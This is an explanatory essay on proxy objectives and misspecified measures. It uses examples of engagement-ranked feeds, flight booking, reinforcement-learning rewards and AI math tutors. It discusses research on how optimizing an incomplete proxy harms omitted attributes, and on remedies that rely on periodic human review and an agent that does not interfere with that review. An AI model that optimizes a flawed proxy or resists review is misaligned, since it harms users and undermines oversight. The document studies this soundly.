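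A designer can also build restraint into the agent. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) favors designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of its options, say the top tenth, instead of always taking the best one. The paper extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and shows that a proxy can do serious harm even when it lists every attribute, if it trades them off at the wrong rates. Its theorems prove that such proxies exist but don't establish how often training would produce one.

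### Holding attributes fixed and revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. The simpler one is an impact limit, which forbids the agent to change any attribute left out of the proxy. If the proxy scores the listed attributes as the principal would value them when the others are at their starting levels, the limit makes every gain in the proxy an equal gain in utility.

In the feed, this remedy prevents the harm but also any gain. Holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves only 2 of the 100 units for the other two attributes, a and q, and (1, 1) is already the best use of them, so utility stays at 16. The remedy would help if the feed started with unused resources. From (0, 0, 7, 7), for example, the agent could raise a and q to 1 each, which would increase utility from 14 to 16.

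The bigger difficulty is that the agent has to leave alone many things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to get around this by penalizing changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This requires a way to decide which attributes should be in it at any moment, and for that they define the sensitivity of an attribute:

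sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂s<sub>i</sub>) ÷ (∂g/∂s<sub>i</sub>)

The first term is how fast utility rises with the attribute, and the second is how fast the attribute uses up the resource, so sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource used. In the feed, sensitivity equals 1/(2s<sub>i</sub>). At the start it is 0.5 for ad revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so shifting a little attention from diversity and well-being to ad revenue and quality gains about seven times as much utility as it loses.

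By Theorem 3, if the proxy consists of the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small enough improvement in it also improves utility. The designer can let the agent work for a while, then recalculate the sensitivities and choose a new proxy. As a and q rise, their sensitivities fall and those of d and w increase. All four sensitivities reach 0.1 at (5, 5, 5, 5), where the designer should stop the agent. If the designer checks late and finds the feed at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), the sensitivities are 0.08 for a and q and 0.13 for d and w, so the right proxy is now d + w, which moves the feed back toward the optimum.

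This guarantee assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a listed one and doesn't waste the resources this frees. An inefficient agent might destroy most of the feed's diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. The guarantee also assumes that the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it, and that it doesn't interfere with the review.

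Meanwhile, the designer has to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including well-being, which was too hard to measure for the proxy. But an occasional survey could be enough, because a review needs only a rough idea of which attributes have become scarce, whereas a proxy for ranking posts needs a number for every post.

Combining the two remedies works best in theory. At each review, the designer puts the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy and holds the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the designer might first pair ad revenue with well-being. The agent brings both to 5, which gives (5, 1, 7, 5) and a utility of 18. Quality is now the most sensitive attribute and diversity the least. Trading those two gives (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20. This procedure always leads to the best possible state if utility and the limit have the right curvature, as they do here, but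 it needs the assumptions of both remedies.

### What engagement ranking does to real feeds

Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, which covers actions such as clicking, liking, replying and watching. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with people from seven platforms. They describe the core of a typical ranking formula as a weighted sum:

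score = k<sub>1</sub> × P(click) + k<sub>2</sub> × P(like) + k<sub>3</sub> × P(reply) + …

P(click) is the estimated probability that this user will click on this post, and the company chooses the weights k. Ranking this way raises engagement. In a 2020 experiment, users given mostly chronological feeds for three months spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

Researchers have to ask users whether they want what the formula selects. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) showed 806 Twitter users the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, in February 2023. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). Users wanted to see the ranked tweets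 slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones (−0.18). Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable proxy for what people want from most tweets but a poor one for political tweets.

A likely reason is that people react to things they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and humility, and compared each person's answers with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the person followed, but −0.15 for the posts the algorithm promoted from among these. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm somewhat favored posts from those accounts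 that went against their values.

X's heavy weighting of replies may explain the tilt. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched users' values. Replies favored those posts much less, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't match their values. Replies made up under 7% of engagement, yet X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally. The mismatch was much weaker for Republicans and disappeared for them in a repeat of the study.

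Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), a summary of this research, says that the better the algorithm reads users' behavior, the further the feed drifts from what they care about. That would match the lower half of the feed table, where the proxy rises and utility falls. But the study compared feeds at one point in time, so it can't show whether the feed drifts, or whether X's users would be better off with a little less optimization or none.

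An experiment on the social network Bluesky gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers built the algorithms and assigned them at random. According to Northwestern's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), 2,000 users each used one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

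Engagement ranking does promote things its users would rather see less of, but there is much weaker evidence that it drives anything they care about to its lowest possible level. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 and found no significant effect on well-being or on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

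These null results don't rule out larger harm. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds leaves everyone else's unchanged, so it can't detect what happens when millions of people learn from a ranking formula which posts get attention. Community well-being is the sort of attribute such experiments would miss.

The model also assumes that the attributes compete, but on real platforms they don't always seem to. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months. One moved up posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and moved down insults and outrage, and another added news from a range of outlets. Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points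 on a 100-point scale.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, as the model predicts for a feed already at its limit, where no other attribute can rise unless engagement falls. On X, however, active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day. If X was trying to maximize active time, its ranking had fallen short, and a company in that position can improve an omitted attribute without losing active time. Stray and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. Their result is only suggestive, because each participant's ranking changed on all three platforms at once, so we can't tell how much of the change in feelings came from X. Participants' feelings improved, but they also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

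### Revising a feed's measure in practice

Real feeds also differ from the model's in that companies keep changing the formula. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. It reported that clicks fell at first but that more users kept coming back in the long run. Many platforms have since added quality scores based on things like whether a post is clickbait or comes from a trusted source.

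Attributes included in the formula this way do seem to benefit. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feeds raised the share of views going to untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary ranking had included terms for quality, which the chronological one mostly dropped. Optimization can therefore improve on a chronological feed as well as make it worse.

The revisions depend on somebody noticing in time that an attribute has become scarce, and Cunningham and colleagues give two examples of how long this can take:

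| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and then rose after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality terms for a test group | Views of posts up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after an experiment of one or two weeks. Based on experiments that short, YouTube would have kept promoting trashy videos and Facebook would have dropped its quality terms. In Theorem 3, the designer knows the sensitivities at each review, but these companies had to wait months or years to learn even whether a change helped or hurt their own business.

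Surveys can provide some of the missing information sooner. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop asked users about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so the platforms train models to predict what everyone else would say. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predictions and real answers.

Replacing engagement with what users say they want can leave a different attribute out of the measure. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets in their study by each user's stated preferences. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Somebody who wants users to see opposing views would have to add that to the measure too.

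Some effects of a feed may also outlast the measure that caused them. In the model, a designer who has gone too far with one proxy can change it, and the agent then restores the lost attributes. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from a chronological feed to X's algorithm made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching other people from the algorithm to a chronological feed didn't move opinions back, partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. The model can't represent this kind of change because it treats what people want as fixed while the agent works.

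## Booking a flight: turning several objectives into one number

Some of the things a feed affects, such as community well-being, are hard even to measure. Booking a flight can be simpler. Suppose a traveler cares about only two attributes, the price and the total travel time, and the booking program's measure includes both. The program has found three flights:

| Flight | Price | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
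| Cheap | €200 | 12 hours |
| Fast | €500 | 5 hours |
| Middle | €380 | 8.5 hours |

None of these flights beats another on both price and time, so the program can't choose one from a complete list of attributes alone. It also needs the number of euros the traveler would pay to save an hour. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) describes 12 mistakes people often make when they try to state trade-offs like this.

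### A constant rate never picks the middle flight

If every hour is worth r euros to the traveler, the program should book the flight with the lowest total cost:

total cost = price + r × hours

If an hour of the traveler's time is worth r euros, the total cost is 200 + 12r for the cheap flight and 500 + 5r for the fast one. These are equal when 7r = 300, or about €43 an hour. The fast flight is the better choice only for a traveler whose time is worth more than that.

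The middle flight never has the lowest total cost, whatever the value of r. It beats the cheap flight only if r is above €51, and the fast flight only if r is below €34. A flight exactly halfway between the cheap and fast ones would have a price of €350 and take 8.5 hours. Its total cost would be the average of theirs, so at least one of them would have a total cost at least as low. The middle flight also takes 8.5 hours but its price is €30 higher, so at least one of the other two always has a lower total cost.

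Any weighted sum has this limit. Adjusting the weights only switches the program's choice from one extreme to the other, never to the middle flight. Even if the middle flight cost €340, the program would book it only at rates between €40 and €46 an hour.

The middle flight can still be a sensible choice. Suppose each of the first nine hours costs the traveler €30, but each later hour costs €80 because it cuts into a night's sleep:

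| Flight | Price | Cost of the time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | €200 | 9 × 30 + 3 × 80 = €510 | €710 |
| Fast | €500 | 5 × 30 = €150 | €650 |
| Middle | €380 | 8.5 × 30 = €255 | €635 |

The middle flight now has the lowest total, because it avoids the expensive late hours without paying for speed the traveler doesn't much need. A constant rate of €30 would have selected the cheap flight, and a constant €80 the fast one, so the designer has to get the shape of the curve right as well as the average rate. If the late hours cost only €50 each, the cheap flight would have the lowest total, at €620.

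### Multiattribute utility

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard theory of such measures in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976, reissued in 1993). Its simplest formula is the additive one:

v(x) = w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + w<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>)

Each x<sub>i</sub> is the level of one attribute. The curve v<sub>i</sub> converts that level to a score from 0 (the worst on offer) to 1 (the best), and the weights w<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. According to slides published by INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, this is the most common value model for decisions with several objectives.

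For the traveler who values sleep, going from €500 to €200 is worth €300, and going from 12 hours to 5 is worth 3 × €80 + 4 × €30 = €360. Dividing each value by their sum, €660, gives weights of 0.45 for price and 0.55 for time. The middle flight scores 0.4 on price and 0.71 on time, for a weighted total of 0.57. The fast flight totals 0.55 and the cheap one 0.45, so the ranking is the same as in the table.

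Adding up separate scores makes sense only if the attributes don't interact. The usual condition is mutual preferential independence: the traveler's preferences over any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. Suppose the traveler also cares about having a desk on board, and would pay €40 to save an hour without a desk but only €15 to save an hour with one. The trade-off between price and time then depends on a third attribute, and no additive formula can represent that. The designer may be able to fix this by changing the attributes, for example by replacing total hours with hours in which the traveler can't work. Given some technical conditions, mutual preferential independence is enough for an additive formula when there are at least three attributes, but with only two, the designer needs a further condition on how the trade-offs fit together.

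Gambles require more. Compare two coin flips:

- heads gives €200 and 5 hours, tails gives €500 and 12 hours
- heads gives €200 and 12 hours, tails gives €500 and 5 hours

Both offer an even chance of each price and each travel time, so an additive measure must rate them equally. A traveler who would hate to pay €500 for a 12-hour trip might prefer the second. If the traveler's attitude to gambles on each attribute doesn't depend on the level of the other, one extra term can represent this:

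u = k<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + (1 − k<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>2</sub>)u<sub>1</sub>u<sub>2</sub>

With k<sub>1</sub> = k<sub>2</sub> = 0.6, the first coin flip is worth 0.5 on average and the second 0.6.

### Weights mean nothing without ranges

A program can't use a statement like "safety matters more than cost" until somebody states the ranges over which safety and cost vary. If two airlines' accident risks differed by one in a billion and their fares by €400, most people would choose the cheaper one. If the risks differed by one in a hundred and the fares by €4, they would choose the safer one, without contradicting their first choice.

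The same problem can arise in a program that already works. Suppose a traveler's time is worth a constant €43 an hour. Seven hours are then worth €300, the same as the difference in price, so price and time each get a weight of 0.5. Now the program finds a fourth flight, which costs €210 and takes 19 hours. Nobody would book it, because the cheap flight costs less and takes less time. But it doubles the range of travel times, so the weight on time should rise to two thirds. If the designer leaves the weights at 0.5, an hour counts for only €21. The cheap flight and the fast flight used to tie, but the cheap one now wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

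Swing weighting avoids this by asking about specific changes. The analyst asks the traveler to imagine a flight with the worst price and time, €500 and 12 hours, and to choose one of the two to improve to its best level. The traveler who values sleep would choose time, so that improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points to give the swing from €500 to €200. An answer of 83 gives weights of 100/183 = 0.55 for time and 83/183 = 0.45 for price.

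We can check the result by asking the traveler what price would make a 12-hour flight as appealing as the fast one. The answer should be €140, because the time the fast flight saves is worth €360.

People don't answer such questions perfectly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compares three methods of eliciting weights in two experiments. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the ranges. When they answered swing or trade-off questions, their weights changed with the ranges, but less than they should have. People also gave the most important attribute more weight with trade-off questions than with the other two methods, so the weights depend partly on how the analyst asks for them.

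The analyst also has to ask questions to draw each attribute's curve. For example, the analyst could ask which travel time is halfway in value between 12 hours and 5 hours, and this traveler should say 9 hours 45 minutes. To answer, the traveler must be able to compare the sizes of two improvements, not just rank flights. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Dyer and Smith disagree about how much this requirement matters. Smith argues that mutual preferential independence already justifies an additive formula. Dyer agrees, but has a reservation about cases where analysts draw each attribute's curve separately.

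Analysts have used these methods on much harder choices than flights. For *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs* (1975), Keeney built a utility function with 11 attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated, and published the dialogue from which he derived it. A patient person can answer questions about such tradeoffs, even those involving deaths, but might answer differently next month, and somebody else might disagree.

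### The objectives people forget

So far the traveler has supplied a full list of attributes. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can produce such a list for their own decisions. Participants first tried to list every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision. They then saw a master list of possible objectives, checked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

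The first two studies were about choosing an MBA program, which the participants had recently done. In the second, they ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The students in the third study were choosing a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through.

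| | MBA program | MBA program, ranked a week later | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Checked as relevant, on average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the participant's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Participants who missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | not ranked |
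| Participants who missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | not ranked |

In every study, people failed to list more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The internship students rated the objectives they had forgotten 6.8 out of 9 for importance, not far below the 7.4 they gave those they had listed. They gave only 2.9 to a made-up objective added to catch careless answers.

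Bond and colleagues also describe a real case. When Seagate, a maker of disk drives, was combining about a dozen software companies it had bought, Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the new organization's objectives. Together they named 39 objectives. The average executive named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one named more than half, although each had about an hour with a professional interviewer and could revise the list afterward.

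The percentages depend somewhat on how finely the master list divides objectives. The internship list includes both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", which many students would consider nearly the same. Participants could match one of their own items to several on the list, which reduces this problem. Bond and colleagues think this generous matching made people look more thorough than they were. But a designer who gave every checked item its own weight would count some objectives twice. Bond and colleagues didn't test whether forgetting objectives led to worse choices.

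Thinking for longer didn't solve the problem, but prompts did help. In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), the same researchers found that people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they saw category names. Challenging them to do better also worked if they were warned that important objectives were missing. A booking program could use both methods, for instance by asking about luggage, arrival time and refunds before it searches.

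### When one number is enough

Suppose the list is now complete and the traveler can answer every question. A single number may still not be able to express what the traveler wants. In reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that it can: everything we mean by goals amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, didn't declare it true or false. They proved that it holds exactly when a person's preferences meet five conditions, given their interpretation of the hypothesis:

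| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z |
| Independence | Someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to one between Y and Z |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y |
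| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step |

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that they are necessary and sufficient for there to be a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as the person would. A correct performance measure therefore exists exactly when these four conditions hold. The fifth is needed only if the score must be given as a reward at each step that depends on that step alone.

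The traveler who values sleep meets the first four conditions but not the fifth. For this traveler, a 9-hour trip is €30 worse than an 8-hour one. Adding an hour's wait before both raises the difference to €80, but adding the same wait before trips of 5 and 4 hours leaves it at €30. A reward that depends only on what happens in the current hour can't give the right penalty, because it doesn't depend on whether that hour is the third or the tenth. Letting the reward also depend on the time elapsed so far solves the problem.

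*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) studies agents whose best next action depends on how much of each reward they have already collected. Such an agent therefore has to keep receiving its rewards once it is in use. This is easy when the reward depends on hours, since any device has a clock, but much harder when it comes from people who rate the agent's work during training.

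### Goals that no single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove two limits on step-by-step rewards. One concerns risk. Somebody might prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Taking the square root of the total gives that preference, as it did in the vacuum cleaner example. But Skalse and Abate show that if two step-by-step rewards rank all possible histories the same way, the totals of one are a rescaled version of the other's. The proof assumes that each step's reward counts at least half as much as the one before. A designer therefore can't make an agent cautious by rewriting the reward at each step while keeping the same ranking of histories.

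This seriously limits reward functions but not performance measures, which score the whole history and so can take the square root at the end. Skalse and Abate acknowledge a related exception for environments where each state can be reached in only one way and so records the history that led to it. They consider this exception impractical because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment.

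The other limit applies when there are several objectives. If options are ranked using their average totals on several rewards, a single step-by-step reward can reproduce that ranking only if a weighted sum of those rewards can. This rules out most other ways of combining the rewards, such as ranking each option by its lowest average total.

The program's choice can depend on whether it combines the scores before or after averaging. Suppose price and time are scored on linear scales from 0 to 1, and the traveler wants the worse of the two scores to be as high as possible. That worse score is 0 for both the cheap flight and the fast flight, and 0.4 for the middle flight. If the program combines the scores for each trip first, the middle flight wins, and a coin flip between the other two is worth 0. If it first averages each score over the coin flip's two outcomes, the coin flip gets 0.5 on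 both price and time and beats the middle flight, even though it always leads to one of the extremes. Scoring each trip gives an ordinary performance measure, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorem is about combining the averages.

Some goals are about averages. Suppose a company wants its employees to travel as fast as possible, but allows an average of only €350 a trip. Always booking the fast flight breaks the budget, so the company prefers always booking the cheap one. Now suppose it follows each policy only if a coin lands heads, and books the cheap flight otherwise. The fast policy becomes a mixture of fast and cheap flights that takes 8.5 hours on average and meets the budget at €350. The cheap policy still books the cheap flight every time, which takes 12 hours. The company now prefers the mixture, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure.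 No score maximized on average can represent this goal, even if it covers the whole history.

A defender of the single number could reply that few companies would refuse to spend an average of €350.01 to save thousands of hours. The budget may be a rough stand-in for an exchange rate between money and time. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, think the objection is more fundamental for living things, because an animal has to keep its temperature and acidity within survivable limits, so its drives are more like minimum requirements than quantities to maximize. But independence fails only if the limit applies to an average. If every single trip had to cost less than €350, the measure could give a very low score to any trip that didn't.

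Strict priorities violate continuity instead. A traveler might always want the fastest flight and use price only to break ties. *VSPO* (2026) proves in a lemma that, for a fixed list of options, a large enough weight on time gives the same choice. For the three flights, any rate above €43 an hour works. But if another flight were one second slower and €300 cheaper, the rate would have to exceed €1 million an hour, and no finite rate works for every possible difference.

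Writing the priority directly into the reward can also go wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system that trains a language model to generate scientific ideas, checks each idea against five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. To put the primary criteria first, the reward counts only those if an idea meets at least four of them, and counts all nine criteria otherwise. With one point per criterion, an idea that meets all nine earns 5 points, while an idea that fails two primary criteria but meets the other seven earns 7.

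Skalse and Abate agree that a designer can always find a reward that makes any single fixed policy optimal. For example, the reward could give one point for booking the middle flight. But they require a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because a learning program in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, and the reward has to rank the imperfect ones too. A reward for booking one particular flight would also be useless the next day, when the flights are different.

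Such goals can still be achieved. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms that handle constraints, priorities and risk directly, and *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) develops methods for a broad class of curved objectives. A designer can specify the goal exactly, without a single score to maximize, by telling such an algorithm to minimize average travel time with an average price of at most €350.

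### Values that may not be comparable

Completeness is the condition philosophers dispute most. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right. So the legal career appears to be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the musical one. Raiffa gave an early version of this argument, about preferences.

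The same test works on flights. If the traveler says the cheap and fast flights are equally good, the program can take €5 off the cheap one. A traveler who was exactly indifferent should now choose it, so if the traveler still can't decide, they weren't indifferent between the original two.

Some philosophers reply that the careers do have a definite ranking and we just don't know it. John Broome defends the view that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so in borderline cases it is indeterminate which career is better. Ruth Chang argues that such options are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor, and Chang thinks one small step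 can't make two artists incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable to Michelangelo too. Raz thinks some refusals to compare are part of what people value. For example, someone offered money to leave their spouse for a month may be indignant at the idea of a price.

Only the first reply implies that there is an exact exchange rate for a designer to discover. Under the others, a single number would impose a ranking that the person doesn't have. One alternative is to use a range of rates and treat one option as better only if it wins at every rate in the range. If the traveler will say only that an hour is worth between €35 and €50, the middle flight is ruled out, because both of the others beat it throughout that range. The choice between the cheap and fast flights stays open, even with a €5 discount. The cheap flight would have to cost less than €150 to win at every rate.

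A program that may choose either flight can lose money by switching between them. It could swap the cheap flight at €200 for the fast one at €510, and later swap that for the cheap flight at €220. Neither swap is worse at every rate, but the traveler ends up paying €20 more for the same flight. Broome answers that a person's first choice also settles later ones, unless the person disowns it. The booking program can apply this by recording the flights it has given up and never ending with one that is worse at every rate than any flight on that record.

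## Tutoring: test scores, learning and what a student wants

The main result of a lesson may take months to show. Russell and Norvig's textbook includes an interactive English tutor among its sample task environments. Oliver Schulte's lecture slides *Intelligent Agents*, which are based on the textbook, change it to a Spanish tutor. This tutor shows exercises, suggestions and corrections on a screen and reads what the student types. Its performance measure is the student's score on a test.

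That may be nearly all that matters to someone who needs a certain score for a college application. Most people learn Spanish in order to use it, and a single test leaves out much of what they want:

| Omitted attribute | How somebody could measure it |
|---|---|
| Retention | Another test, months later |
| Transfer to new problems | Problems unlike those in the lessons |
| Independence | Work the student does without the tutor |
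| Time | Hours spent on lessons and homework |
| Motivation | Partly, by asking students or seeing whether they keep studying |
| Honesty | Partly, by checking the tutor's statements and whose work the student hands in |

A designer could add retention, transfer, independence and time to the measure, though the retention score would arrive long after the lesson. Motivation and honesty are harder to measure. A student who signs up for another year of Spanish may have come to love the language or just need the credits. Checking the tutor's statements can catch a wrong verb ending, but nobody has a good test for whether a lesson made a student more curious or more willing to pass off someone else's work as their own.

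### Practice scores and exam scores

The easiest score to collect is how well students do while using the tutor. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared this score with students' scores on exams taken without AI in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in fall 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's math. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both scores counted toward students' grades.

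The researchers divided the classes into three groups, which differed only in the help available during practice. One group had its notes and textbook. Another had GPT Base, a chat program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 with a prompt containing the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The last group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a much longer prompt. For each problem, teachers supplied the correct solution, common mistakes and advice on responding to them. The prompt included instructions to ask for the student's own work first, give hints gradually and never provide the full solution.

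The scores below are out of 1. Each AI group's score is the textbook group's average plus Bastani and colleagues' estimate of the program's effect.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

Compared with the textbook, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, GPT Tutor and the textbook were about level, while GPT Base was clearly worse than both and lowered scores by 17% relative to the textbook. A school that went by practice scores would wrongly conclude that GPT Base had improved its students' math, and would credit GPT Tutor with a large gain that didn't show up in the exam. The margin of error for GPT Tutor's effect on the exam is about 0.025 either way, so it may have helped or harmed slightly.

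The likely reason is that students copied answers. Their most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent that message ten times for each practice problem, GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time. GPT-4's logical errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. If students had studied the wrong methods, they would probably have used them again in the exam.

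Today's models make far fewer mistakes in high-school math, but that may not help students learn. The researchers' estimates imply that, for a problem GPT-4 always solved correctly, GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.36, about as much as GPT Tutor did. Its estimated effect on exam scores was still slightly negative, at −0.035, but not distinguishable from zero. A more accurate chatbot could therefore widen the gap between students' practice scores and what they have learned.

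Students' opinions were no better a measure. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. Scoring a tutor by these opinions would also reward it for pleasing students.

The exam measured how well students worked on their own, but it came right after practice and used similar problems, so it showed little about retention or transfer. GPT Tutor's prompt both gave GPT-4 the correct solutions and told it to withhold answers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

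### Trials that found gains

Other trials have found that students learn more with AI, and some of them measured things that the Turkish exam didn't. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested retention. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. Everyone then took a test without it, and those who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, on another test without AI, the gap was 3.9 points.

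Neither result is completely secure. Students with AI broke the rules of the first test more often than those without it, and leaving out all students who admitted doing so cuts the estimated effect roughly in half. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but a gap of at least 3.9 points would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if AI made no difference.

Most students who used AI asked it to explain things. Probably fewer than ten had it do the writing for them. These students handed in better essays than students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote another essay on their own. This resembles the GPT Base result, though the group is tiny and its members chose how to use AI.

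*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that measured transfer, among other outcomes. In the trial, 165 students at five British secondary schools got help by chat on Eedi's math platform. Students who chatted with Google's LearnLM, supervised by human tutors, later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone.

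A longer trial shows why time belongs on the list. Chung, Zhang and colleagues followed 770 high-school students in Taipei through a five-month programming course (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). All had the same AI tutor. Half got practice problems in a fixed order, while for the other half an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty to suit the student. The students with adapted problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written final exam. The benefit was 0.215 standard deviations for beginners and almost zero for students with some experience.

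Both groups completed about the same number of problems. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the extra time and attempts students spent on them. A measure based only on the exam would favor the algorithm, but a student with a job after school might not want to spend the extra time. Because everyone had the AI tutor, we can't tell from the trial whether the tutor itself helped.

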